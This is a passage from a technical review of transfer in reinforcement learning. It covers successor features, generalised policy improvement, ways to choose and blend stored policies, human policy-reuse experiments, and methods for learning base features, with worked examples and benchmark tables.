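The agent also did well in a version that replaced hand-made features with ones learned from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. This version reached good performance sooner than the agent with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active over most of the space, which gave the agent more frequent signals to learn from than features that are zero except at an object. When they added 15 worthless objects to the rooms and random noise to the features, performance declined gradually.

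In the experiment with the two-jointed arm, the agent trained on four of 12 target positions, for 200,000 steps each. As it trained, it also got better at reaching the eight test targets, which it never practiced. The base features made this easier because they were the negative distances to all 12 targets. The agent was therefore learning to predict its distance to the test targets during training, and the researchers supplied the weights that selected one of them. The transfer consisted of acting on those predictions by combining four policies for reaching other places.

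### From hand-made features to rewards

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) later addressed two weaknesses of this work. The second theorem covered only rewards that are exact weighted sums of the features, and someone had to provide the features.

For the first problem, they proved a bound that holds for any reward r. The agent picks weights w whose reward r_w = φ·w approximates r, and uses GPI with those weights. The loss is then at most

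$$\lVert Q^{*}-Q^{\pi}\rVert_{\infty}\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\lVert r-r_w\rVert_{\infty}+\min_j\lVert r_w-r_j\rVert_{\infty}+\varepsilon\right)$$

where r_j is the reward of the j-th stored task and the double bars stand for the largest difference over all states and actions. The first term measures how far the reward lies outside the linear span, the set of all rewards that can be written exactly as weighted sums of the features. If r is inside the span, that term is zero and the earlier guarantee returns.

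The buyer who pays 1, but only for a delivery containing both metals, is outside the span. In the closest weighted sum, each metal has a price of about 0.385. The centre is then valued at 0.615 instead of 1 and a single metal at 0.385 instead of 0, an error of 0.385 in both cases. At M the agent still prefers the centre and makes the sale. At S it estimates that a single metal is worth 0.385 and going forward is worth 0.346, so it chooses the single metal and earns nothing when 0.9 was available. The first term of the bound alone is 7.7. As before, the theorem describes a gradual loss, and its bound is much too large to be useful.

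For the second problem, the researchers used the rewards of the training tasks as features. Suppose these rewards are different weighted sums of some unknown features. With enough independent tasks, the features can be written as weighted sums of the training rewards, and so can any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Each entry of ψ is then the ordinary action value of one policy on one training task. In the fork world, with one task that rewards copper and one that rewards tin, the pair (0.9, 0) means that going forward and then following policy 1 has a value of 0.9 on the copper task and 0 on the tin task.

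Using rewards as features also made training more stable. When a network learns φ and ψ together, it is predicting sums of features that keep changing, and the policies that depend on ψ determine the data used to learn φ. Barreto and colleagues found this circular process unstable in practice. With rewards as features, the agent can train ψ on the rewards it receives, so errors in its estimate of φ don't carry over into ψ.

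The researchers tested the method in a 3D room that the agent saw only through 84-by-84-pixel first-person images. The room contained five objects of each of four types, and whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared elsewhere. Each episode lasted one minute. Each of the four training tasks gave a reward of 1 for one type of object and 0 for the others. The nine test tasks used new combinations of rewards, some of them negative. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

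One version of the agent kept its four policies fixed on a test task and learned only w, by fitting the rewards it received. It performed well almost immediately, in an environment where learning from scratch took hundreds of millions of steps. On some tasks, agents that trained a new policy in the ordinary way eventually matched or outperformed it. A second version used GPI from the start while also learning a new policy for the test task, and did best on almost all the tasks.

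*Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) is less favorable, saying that the 2018 agent had limited success with zero-shot transfer and mainly showed that further training helps. The results support each view on different tasks. When all the rewards were positive, the two versions performed almost identically, and the agent kept switching among its four old policies even when a new one was available. When some rewards were negative, the agent gradually switched to the new policy, and the second version performed better. The agent can collect two kinds of object by alternating between policies that collect one kind each, but negative rewards require it to avoid objects, which none of the four training tasks gave it a reason to learn.

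The researchers also replaced the training tasks with a set whose rewards could not distinguish the third type of object from the fourth. Transfer suffered on some tasks that required the distinction, but the overall effect was small. The choice of stored policies can matter more than the range of rewards the training tasks span. Suppose each training task instead gave a reward of −1 for picking up a particular type of object. These tasks would span the same rewards as the original ones, since reversing the signs of the weights recovers the originals. But standing still is optimal in all four new tasks, so the agent could learn four copies of a policy that never moves. On a task that rewards collecting objects, GPI would then lead the agent to an object only if a single action was enough to pick it up.

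## Which policies to store, and how to blend them

GPI's performance depends on its library of stored policies, so the agent needs a way to choose training tasks before it knows which tasks it will face.

### Policies as points, tasks as directions

From a given starting state, a policy's successor features are a list of expected totals, one per base feature. With two features, that list is a point on a plane. In the fork world with copper and tin, going left from S gives (1, 0) and going right gives (0, 1). Going forward first gives (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) or, by way of the centre, (0.72, 0.72). An agent that picks among these policies at random gets an average of their points, so the achievable totals fill a pentagon whose corners are these five points.

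A task is a direction w on the same plane. A policy's value is the dot product of its point and w, so the best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in the direction of w. As the price of tin rises relative to that of copper, the furthest point changes from (1, 0) to (0.72, 0.72) and then to (0, 1). The policies at these three points form a convex coverage set, meaning they include a best policy for every choice of non-negative weights.

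The earlier library had only policies 1 and 2, the two ends of this upper boundary. Policy 3, trained for w = (1, 1), goes forward and takes the centre. Once the agent stores policy 3, the value of going forward from S rises from 0.9 to 1.44, and GPI picks the forward route, which it used to miss. The same reasoning works for any convex coverage set, because the library contains a best policy for the new task and GPI does at least as well as every policy in the library.

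### Choosing the next task to train on

There are infinitely many possible weights, so the agent can't train on all of them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) adapts a procedure from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents that trade off several rewards. Its weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so in the fork world a single number p, copper's share of the weight, describes each task.

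Training starts with the two extreme tasks, copper only and tin only, which give policies 1 and 2. Their values at S are p and 1 − p. The higher of the two values, plotted against p, forms a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. A point like this, where the best stored policy changes, is called a corner weight. The next training task is always a corner weight.

If there are several, the agent estimates how much it could gain at each by finding the highest value consistent with the optimal values it has already found. At p = 0.5, neither metal's total can exceed 1, because 1 was the best result when only that metal had a price. The value therefore can't exceed 1, and the stored policies give 0.5, so the possible gain is 0.5. The agent trains first where this optimistic estimate is largest.

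Training at p = 0.5 finds the policy through the centre, which has a value of 0.72. Two new kinks, at p = 0.28 and p = 0.72, replace the old one. The possible gain at each is about 0.12, but training there finds no policy with a value above 0.72. No corner weights remain, so the procedure stops after five training runs with three policies.

The agent can ignore weights that aren't at corners. Between neighboring corners, the best stored value is a straight line, while the optimal value is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines. The gap between the two is therefore largest at one of the corners, so if the agent can't improve at any corner, it can't improve in between. If each training run is within ε of the optimum, the finished set is also within ε for every weight it covers.

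The guarantee doesn't cover negative weights. Alegre and colleagues justify their restriction by noting that rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. However, multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative weight positive, so the guarantee excludes the earlier prices (2, −1), under which the agent pays to dispose of tin. A designer could include them by adding the negative of the tin feature as a third feature, which enlarges the set of tasks.

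Alegre and colleagues first tested the procedure on a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After three training runs, GPI could reproduce every policy in the convex coverage set from the three stored policies. The fork world shows how this is possible. Policy 3 alone is enough there, because going left or right at S departs from it only once. On a simulated two-jointed arm with four targets, the procedure solved the problem after five training runs. Choosing tasks at random, or by the worst-case rule described below, had still not solved it after three times as many.

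### Fewer policies, or all of them

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) need only one policy per feature. They train each policy with a positive weight on its feature and negative weights on all the others, so it learns to collect one kind of item and avoid the rest. They prove that GPI over this set gets the highest possible total reward on every task, including tasks with negative weights. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent can collect every item of one kind without touching any other kind. It also ignores discounting, so a slow route counts as much as a fast one.

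They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with two types of item. Two policies trained this way did well on all 17 test tasks. The usual two policies, each trained with a weight of 1 on one type and 0 on the other, failed when one type was harmful because neither had learned to avoid anything, as in the 3D room. Adding more policies to the successful pair made no difference.

The fork world violates the assumptions because the centre yields both metals at once. Alver and Precup's recipe would produce policies 1 and 2 there, the pair that misses the centre route. The recipe also did poorly when Alegre and colleagues tried it in a four-room world with discounting.

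In *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021), Tom Zahavy and others always train on the task for which the best stored policy has the lowest value, and stop when that lowest value no longer rises. This quickly produces varied policies, and in the four-room world it led for the first five training runs before Alegre and colleagues' procedure overtook it. But a task with a low value may be hard, while an easier task still has room for improvement. If training in the fork world starts with equal prices, the first policy goes through the centre and is worth 0.72 for every p. No further training can raise the worst case above 0.72, so training stops before finding both of the other corners.

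*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) stores the entire set of achievable feature totals for each state instead of a list of policies. The set for M in the fork world is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). To find the set for S, the agent shrinks this triangle by the discount factor, adds the points for going left and right, and fills in everything between them, which gives the five-sided shape described earlier. This update finds the centre route without training for any particular w, because it considers going forward together with every possible way of continuing from M. The agent can then read off the best policy for any w, including one with negative weights, or a policy that matches the feature totals of a demonstration. However, the agent needs an accurate model of the environment, and the sets become very complicated. Brantley and colleagues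 computed them only for small, known environments and say that their implementation does not scale to large, unknown ones.

### Changing the weights from moment to moment

In all these methods, w stays fixed for the whole task. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) instead adds a second learner, the controller, which picks a w based on the current state. The agent follows the GPI policy for that w until stopping, which is an extra action, has a higher value than continuing. The controller then picks again. The name comes from an analogy with a piano, in which the stored policies are keys and each w is a chord. The controller learns from the reward of the actual task, which doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features.

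With such a controller, policies 1 and 2 are enough to serve the buyer who pays only for a delivery containing both metals. At S, the controller picks w = (−1, −1). Going left or right is worth −1, while going forward is worth −0.9 because discounting shrinks a later negative reward, so the agent goes forward. At M, the controller switches to w = (1, 1), and the agent takes the centre and makes the sale.

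Ties aside, no fixed w produces this behavior with these two policies. The agent goes forward only if both weights are negative, and in that case it never takes the centre. The weights used at S are also the reverse of what the buyer wants. In the Option Keyboard, w steers the agent, and the reward that trains the controller defines the task.

Barreto and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent has to keep two nutrients within set limits. Both nutrients run down over time, so a food that is useful now may be harmful later. The agent stored one policy for each nutrient, and its controller chose among eight combinations of seeking, avoiding and ignoring the nutrients. A controller that could only switch between the two stored policies did well or badly depending on the limits. The controller with all eight combinations found useful behavior even where the stored policies were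 of little use alone.

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target that moved each time the robot got there. Its three stored policies made it walk in directions 120 degrees apart. The controller chose the direction of travel, and GPI produced walks in directions the robot had never practiced. The robot learned the task faster than one that controlled its joints directly, even counting the time spent learning the three stored policies. With more directions to choose from, the controller took longer to learn but performed better in the end.

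The researchers designed these features and policies by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) instead derives the keys from the successor representation, using policies that follow its leading eigenvectors. In *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard*, Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) also learned the features and the task weights. Their agent used images to place objects near one another in a 3D playroom. It transferred to long tasks faster than the comparison methods, though its controller still needed training on each new task.

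*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing which policies to store. A convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features, but a controller can make up for missing policies. The method starts with one policy and trains a controller that receives the state and the task's weights. It then looks for tasks in which some action would improve on the controller's choices. The stored policies can't produce the best behavior in those tasks, so the agent trains a new policy for one of them. The finished library is never larger than the smallest convex coverage set, and with exact learning the controller is optimal for every non-negative weighting without further training. The library can also handle some rewards that aren't weighted sums of the features, as long as the best action in each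 state is one that an optimal policy for some weighted sum would take.

In a mining task with three features, two or three stored policies gave nearly optimal results. On a robot arm that moves a block, the new method's advantage over the 2022 procedure grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same amount of experience, and the new method used half of it to train the controller. In another test, the agent had to collect all items of one type before any of the other, which no fixed weights can express. A controller using the new library learned this faster than one using Alver and Precup's policies, and a deep Q-network trained from scratch failed to learn it. The deep Q-network eventually learned Alver and Precup's version of the task, so the failure was probably due as much to the training conditions as to the task.

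### Do people reuse policies?

In 2021, Momchil Tomov and colleagues tested whether people solve new tasks in a similar way. Carvalho and colleagues describe the experiment in their survey, which Tomov co-wrote. Participants made two choices in a row in an environment whose layout stayed the same while the reward weights changed. In the survey's illustration, one training task rewards food for a hungry person, another rewards something to wake up a groggy person, and the test task rewards both, plus entertainment. There was only one test trial, so participants couldn't learn the answer by trial and error. They tended to follow whichever training policy did better on the new task, even when a planner with a full model would have taken a different, better route. Someone repeating old habits would have ignored the new weights.

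Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, followed this up with 38 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants saw the prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities, each with its own fixed stock of gems. During training, cities 1 and 4 were always the best choices. The test tasks had new prices and no feedback, and the best choice was always city 2 or 3. The profits follow from the stocks and prices:

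| Prices of the three gems | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 |

Participants chose city 1 or 4 on 69 percent of test trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93 percent of the time. Repetition alone can't explain this, since the better city depended on the new prices.

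The results are weaker evidence for GPI itself. Each trial consists of a single choice, so a city's successor features are just its stock of gems, whatever policy the agent follows. An agent that knew all four stocks and compared every action, as GPI does, would choose city 2 or 3, as a planner would. The model that Hall-McMaster and colleagues tested predicts reuse because it compares only the two choices that were best in training. Participants may also have known less about cities 2 and 3, which they had rarely visited. Those who remembered these stocks less accurately reused the old choices more often. Reuse also lost little reward, since always picking the better of cities 1 and 4 earns an average of 165 per trial, compared with 180 for the best choices. Participants averaged 147.

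The scans gave partial support. From activity during test trials, the researchers could decode the better of the two trained choices with 28 percent accuracy in visual areas and 26 percent in prefrontal areas, where chance is 25 percent. They found no sign of the gem counts an agent would need to calculate the profits.

On the last task in the table, participants split evenly between city 4 and the best choice, city 3. Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest that some people may have estimated values for new prices from their similarity to familiar ones, without comparing stored policies. The brain data fit this explanation less well, because on that task the scans showed stronger evidence of the trained choice than of the best one, for which the evidence stayed at chance level.

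## One network for all tasks, and the choice of base features

A library of stored policies needs a separate set of successor features for every policy in it. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced the library with a single network that takes the task as an extra input. The network computes ψ(s, a, z), where the task vector z has one entry per base feature. The output estimates the successor features of the policy that is best when the reward weights are z, and that policy comes from the network itself:

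$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a\,\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

Borsa and colleagues call these predictions universal successor features. For a task with weights w, the agent sets z = w and takes the highest-valued action in each state. It doesn't compare stored policies, so choosing an action takes the same amount of computation however many behaviors the network has learned.

If the network is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for every reward in the linear span of the base features. To see why, write the Bellman equation for ψ and multiply both sides by z:

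$$\begin{aligned}\psi(s,a,z)&=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s',\pi_z(s'),z)\right]\\\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z&=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')\cdot z+\gamma\max_{a'}\psi(s',a',z)\cdot z\right]\end{aligned}$$

The second line has a maximum because π_z picks the action with the highest ψ·z. That line is the equation for the optimal action values under the reward φ·z. The equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so ψ·z is the optimal action value and π_z is an optimal policy.

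### Training on sampled task vectors

There are infinitely many task vectors z, so training samples them at random. For each transition in the data and each sampled z, the agent applies the usual temporal-difference update for ψ, taking a′ to be the action π_z would choose in s′. The agent's current task only affects which transitions it collects, so it can learn policies it never follows. Borsa and colleagues drew z from a normal distribution centred on the current task's weights. Methods with no training tasks sample more widely. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so these methods only need to sample directions.

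This sampling helps with the fork problem, where the policies for copper and for tin both miss the route through the centre. Borsa and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a traveler wants coffee, food or both. The traveler can go straight to the best café or the best restaurant, or accept a small penalty to look around and then choose among places that serve both. The two training tasks were coffee only and food only. With GPI over the two exact policies, the traveler never looks around, which is a mistake for most of the 50 test mixtures. A network trained on the same two tasks, but with z drawn from all mixtures, soon came close to optimal.

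The older way to put all tasks in one network is a universal value function, which Tom Schaul and others proposed in 2015. It takes a task's reward weights w as an input and outputs the optimal action value Q*(s, a, w), so w both selects the policy and determines how it is valued. Universal successor features use a separate input z to select the policy, and ψ(s, a, z)·w is the value of policy π_z under reward weights w. Setting z = w gives back the universal value function.

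A universal value function generalizes to new tasks if similar weights have similar values. Values change continuously with the weights, but the successor features of the best policy can jump. In the fork world, ψ for going forward from S is (0.9, 0) when tin is worth less than a quarter as much as copper. When tin is worth more than that, the best policy takes the centre and ψ becomes (0.72, 0.72). If copper is worth 4 and tin is worth 1, both policies have a value of 3.6, so the value doesn't jump. A network that smooths out the jump in ψ will predict a mixture of the two vectors that neither policy produces.

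GPI can reduce the effect of such errors. The agent picks any set of candidate task vectors, uses the network to compute ψ for each, and applies the usual GPI rule with the new weights w. Including w among the candidates removes the gap between the new task and the nearest candidate, but the network may be least accurate there. Including the training tasks adds policies that the network has probably learned well.

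Borsa and colleagues compared these choices in a 3D room like the earlier one, again with one training task for each of four types of object. On new combinations of rewards, all versions of the network did considerably better than ordinary universal value functions, even when w was the only candidate. Adding the four training tasks as candidates clearly helped. Leaving out w and using only the training tasks was sometimes better still, especially when some rewards were negative. But when they sampled z more widely during training, the version with w alone improved until it almost matched GPI.

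Many later systems don't use GPI, which allows a simpler training target. Only the number ψ(s, a, z)·z affects the choice of action, so Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, train that number instead of all of ψ and report better performance. As in Chua and colleagues' network, the individual entries of ψ may then be wrong, which would be a problem if the system used GPI.

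*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives an error bound for universal successor features that no longer includes the distance to the nearest training task. The remaining terms are the error in ψ and the part of the reward outside the linear span of the base features. Training ψ cannot reduce the reward term.

### Two features for a ring

Borsa and colleagues' features recorded which type of object the agent picked up, and the earlier 3D agent used its training tasks' rewards as features. When nobody knows the tasks in advance, the agent needs another source for its features φ. In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) raise where to get φ as one of the basic questions that any practical version of the method must answer.

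Touati and colleagues use a ring to show how much depends on the answer. An agent can move left or right around a cycle of n states, and its task is to reach whichever state someone names. The obvious choice is one feature per state, which takes n features. But two are enough:

$$\phi(s)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi s}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi s}{n}\right)$$

Setting z = φ(g) sends the agent to state g. The reward φ(s)·z is the cosine of the angle between s and g. On a clock face with 12 states, the reward is 1 at the goal, 0.87 one hour to either side and −1 at the opposite hour. The best policy for this reward takes the shorter way round to g. On a grid that wraps around in d directions, with n states in each, 2d features of this kind are enough for all n^d goals, so a 100-by-100 grid needs four features instead of 10,000.

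A reward of 1 at g and 0 elsewhere is outside the span of the sine and cosine. The agent still behaves optimally because a reward inside the span has the same best policy. Being in the span is therefore sufficient for good behavior but not necessary.

Two features can't represent every reward. Suppose the clock has equal rewards at 12 and at 6. The features of the two goals cancel, so the closest weighted sum has z = (0, 0) and the agent has no reason to move either way. Adding a sine and cosine that complete two cycles per lap would solve this, because the new cosine peaks at both 12 and 6.

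Position coordinates work badly as base features in a maze. A reward that is a weighted sum of x and y rises steadily in one direction, so it can send the agent toward a far wall but can't make it stop in the middle. The ring's two features are also coordinates, but they work because every point on a circle is the furthest one in some direction. In Touati and colleagues' maze experiments, features trained to reconstruct the state failed for this reason. The pair (x, y) already describes the state perfectly, so there was nothing for the training to improve.

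### Diversity, smoothness and distance

Hansen and colleagues' method, VISR, learns features by making policies distinguishable. It draws a task vector z, runs the policy π_z, and asks how much the features of the visited states reveal about z. The measure is mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about z from seeing the features. Computing it exactly is hard, so VISR trains a model q to guess z from the features and maximizes a lower bound:

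$$I(z;\phi(s))\ \ge\ H(z)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z\mid\phi(s))\right]$$

H(z), the uncertainty about z before any observation, is fixed. If φ and z have length 1 and log q is φ(s)·z plus a constant, the loss is −φ(s)·z. Training the features and training the policy then both increase φ(s)·z, which has the form of a reward that successor features can handle. APS, which Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, instead estimates the mutual information from distances between neighboring points.

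Both methods collect their own data as they learn. Distinguishable behavior isn't necessarily useful, though, and Touati and colleagues found APS better at collecting varied data than at solving new tasks from its features. They also point to a dispute over whether APS and similar methods are really unsupervised, because training used end-of-episode signals. These signals are closely related to the test tasks in some common environments, and results dropped sharply without them.

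Laplacian features instead vary as slowly as possible along the paths in the data. Yifan Wu, George Tucker and Ofir Nachum adapted a loss for them from graph drawing in 2018. Leaving out a constant, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(s_t)-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}]-I\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the features of consecutive states together. On its own, it would give every state the same features. The second term, an orthogonality penalty, is zero only if each feature has an average square of 1 and any two different features have an average product of 0, so that no feature duplicates another.

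The solutions are eigenfunctions of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which here means patterns that one random step, on average, only rescales. On the 12-state ring, the cosine's average over a state's two neighbors is 0.87 times its value at that state. The constant pattern changes least, followed by the sine and cosine, so minimizing this loss with three features gives the constant and the two features that the ring needs. In Touati and colleagues' comparison of ten kinds of features, Laplacian eigenfunctions were the only ones that worked reliably with successor features.

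Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, look for features in which straight-line distance equals travel time. Their method, HILP, trains φ so that ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ approximates the smallest number of steps from s to g. It treats minus this distance as the value of a task that costs 1 per step until the agent reaches g, and minimizes the temporal-difference error

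$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\tau\left(-\mathbb{1}(s\ne g)-\gamma\lVert\bar\phi(s')-\bar\phi(g)\rVert+\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(g)\rVert\right)\right]$$

The bars mark the target network. The function ℓ_τ squares the error but gives more weight to outcomes that are better than expected, which pushes the estimate toward the best route in the data instead of the average one. The agent then learns policies for the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, with z drawn uniformly from all directions. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the distance travelled in direction z, so the agent learns to go as far as it can in each direction of the feature space.

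An exact match between distance and travel time is often impossible. In a ring of four states, A, B, C and D, A and C are two steps apart and B is one step from each, so B must lie halfway between them. D must lie there too, but B and D are also two steps apart. Distance is also the same in both directions, but travel time may not be, since a robot may fall over much faster than it can get up. Park and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They use the distances only to learn φ and then train new values for the policies, which reduces the effect of the errors.

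### Features that predict themselves

Another group of methods learns features whose future values are predictable. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, encode a state as h₀ = φ(s₀) and use a learned model to predict the features that follow from the actions in the data, without returning to the actual states in between. The loss compares the predictions h₁, h₂ and so on with the features of the states that did follow:

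$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert h_t-\bar\phi(s_t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^{\top}]-I\rVert^2$$

The first term can be minimized perfectly by making φ the same for every state, which makes it trivial to predict but useless. The usual precaution is to take the targets from a target network. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevents complete collapse, but the features of different states still grow more alike during training. Their weighted sums then become nearly constant, so the agent can represent fewer distinct rewards.

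The orthogonality penalty, also used in the Laplacian loss, keeps the features from becoming identical across states. Jajoo and colleagues fix the length of φ at √d, where d is the number of features. If every state had the same values for all 512 features, the penalty would be 512 × 511, or 261,632. Even a weight of λ = 0.01 stopped the features from converging, and λ = 1 gave the best results. When they plotted the features of 10,000 positions in a simple navigation task, the layout of the space was recognizable only with the penalty.

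On 16 tasks with simulated walkers, a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a moving point, the method averaged 586 out of a possible 1,000. Forward-backward representations, which learn features and long-run predictions together, averaged 576, and an untrained network used as φ averaged 170. The gap between the trained methods is small given that each had only four training runs. The new method's advantage was clearer on six datasets with little variety. It had the highest average on five of them, and its mean normalized score across all six was 74, compared with 64 for HILP and 49 for forward-backward representations. Jajoo and colleagues attribute this to learning φ only from actions in the data. Methods that learn features from the agent's own policies have to estimate the results of actions that the data may not contain. On a simulated humanoid, the new method was best at sitting on the ground,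 with a score of 98 against 27 for the next best, but it scored only 5 at crouching, where another method reached 93.

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, take the opposite side of that trade and predict what the agent's own policies will encounter over the long run. Their loss is essentially the Bellman error for universal successor features:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\psi(e(s),a,z)-\bar\phi(s')-\gamma\,\bar\psi(\bar e(s'),a',z)\rVert^2$$

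Here e is a separate encoder for the state, and a′ is the action π_z takes in s′. The error trains both e and ψ, and a mirror-image loss trains φ to predict the future values of e. With two encoders, a robot in a building can use joint angles and speeds to control its movement while its base features describe its location. Kulkarni and colleagues had earlier chosen not to train their features on the Bellman error, for fear that the features would collapse. Bagatella and colleagues prove that in a simplified version, if the predictors adapt much faster than the encoders, the averages in the orthogonality penalty never change. Features that start out distinct therefore stay distinct, though the practical version still adds the penalty.

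They compared the method with earlier ones on 65 tasks, giving every method the same kind of network and similar tuning. The first two rows below are average returns out of 1,000 on control tasks, and the last two are success rates in percent on navigation and manipulation tasks.

| Tasks and input | Laplacian | HILP | Latent dynamics prediction | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
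| Control, images | 293 | 391 | 526 | 456 | 629 |
| Control, joint readings | 591 | 620 | 610 | 648 | 661 |
| Navigation and manipulation, images | 31 | 33 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| Navigation and manipulation, joint readings | 15 | 38 | 27 | 39 | 38 |

TD-JEPA has a large lead only on control from images. A comparison on those tasks suggests that the lead comes from predicting many steps ahead and doing so under its own policies. Features trained to predict one step ahead scored 514, features trained to predict many steps under the behavior in the data scored 582, and TD-JEPA scored 629. The methods differ more on individual tasks than the averages in the last row suggest. With joint readings as input, HILP succeeded at moving a single cube 74 percent of the time and TD-JEPA 34 percent, while in one ant maze forward-backward representations succeeded 52 percent of the time and HILP 2 percent.

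Small gaps in such tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another, because tuning can matter as much as the choice of loss. For example, HILP averaged 796 on the walker in Bagatella and colleagues' experiments but about 348 in Jajoo and colleagues' experiments, which used data from the same benchmark.

### The best features in theory

All these losses are based on an intuition about what makes features useful, and none measures how well the agent will do on later tasks. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) asks which features give the highest expected return when rewards may not be weighted sums of those features. The answer depends on which tasks are likely, so he considers three broad families. The first assigns an independent random reward to every state and action, the second puts a single reward at a random place, and the third scatters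 a random number of rewards with random sizes and signs.

To make the problem solvable, he assumes strong behavior cloning. The agent pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. The penalty is proportional to a temperature T, and T is so large that the agent only adjusts the reference policy slightly. It therefore needs the successor features of that policy alone. If A lists the true advantages, meaning how much better each action is than the reference policy's average in the same state, and Â is the agent's estimate of them, then the agent's return after the penalty is

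$$G=G_0+\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\left(\lVert A\rVert^2-\lVert\hat A-A\rVert^2\right)+O(1/T^2)$$

where G₀ is the return of the reference policy. Only errors in the comparison between actions reduce the return. The best features are therefore the reward functions with the largest advantages for their size, and this turns out to be true for all three families. A reward that is the same everywhere gives no reason to prefer any action, so the constant function is the least useful feature of all. Among Laplacian eigenfunctions, it comes first.

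The other differences from Laplacian features are subtler. Let P contain the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the reference policy, and let Δ = I − γP. Laplacian features are the smallest eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ*, where the star denotes the time-reversed version. In a deterministic environment with γ close to 1, Ollivier's optimal features are the largest eigenfunctions of

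$$\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^{*}$$

The matrix Δ⁻¹ is the successor representation with the present counted as a visit, so the optimal features average the forward and backward versions of long-run predictions, while Laplacian features average the forward and backward versions of single steps. The two kinds of features agree if every transition is equally frequent in both directions. This is never true of a moving body, which would have to reverse its velocity in a single action. When the discount factor is near 1, the best features capture how the reward varies over long distances, and when it is near 0, they capture differences between the actions available in the same state.

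Ollivier also rules out choosing features by how closely the estimated values satisfy the Bellman equation on sample tasks. For random rewards and for random goals, the expected squared Bellman error, in suitable units, is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of features. With 1,000 pairs and 50 independent features, it is 950 regardless of how good the features are.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the agents described above, most of which take the highest-valued action even when it is far from anything the reference policy would do. Ollivier argues that staying close to the data is reasonable for an agent that has learned only from that data, but strong regularization limits how much the agent can improve on mediocre behavior. He gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features. Of the features Touati and colleagues tested, Laplacian and forward-backward features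 come closest to his solution, which may explain why they did best.

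## Forward-backward representations

The methods described so far choose base features and then learn to predict them, so they lose any part of a reward outside the linear span of those features. In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) start from the successor measure, a prediction that needs no features and extends the successor representation to environments with infinitely many states.

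### Time spent in regions

A robot whose joint angles vary continuously almost never reaches exactly the same state twice, so the expected number of visits to any single state is usually zero. But the robot does spend time in regions, such as the set of all states in which its torso is more than a metre off the ground. For each region X, the successor measure gives the expected discounted time the agent will spend there:

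$$M^{\pi}(s,a,X)=\Pr(s_1\in X)+\gamma\Pr(s_2\in X)+\gamma^2\Pr(s_3\in X)+\dots$$

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent reaches after it takes action a in state s and then follows π. With a discount factor of 0.9, the measure of all states together is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a region with a measure of 5 takes up half of the agent's discounted future. To get the action value for any reward r, the agent weights the reward in each part of the state space by the time it will spend there:

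$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\int r(s')\,M^{\pi}(s,a,ds')$$

Replacing r with a list of base features φ gives the successor features for φ. The successor measure therefore determines the successor features for every φ, so there is no need to choose φ in advance.

A network can't store a number for every region. Blier and colleagues instead train it to output a density m(s, a, s′), which compares the agent's future with the distribution ρ of states in the training data:

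$$M^{\pi}(s,a,ds')=m^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,\rho(ds')$$

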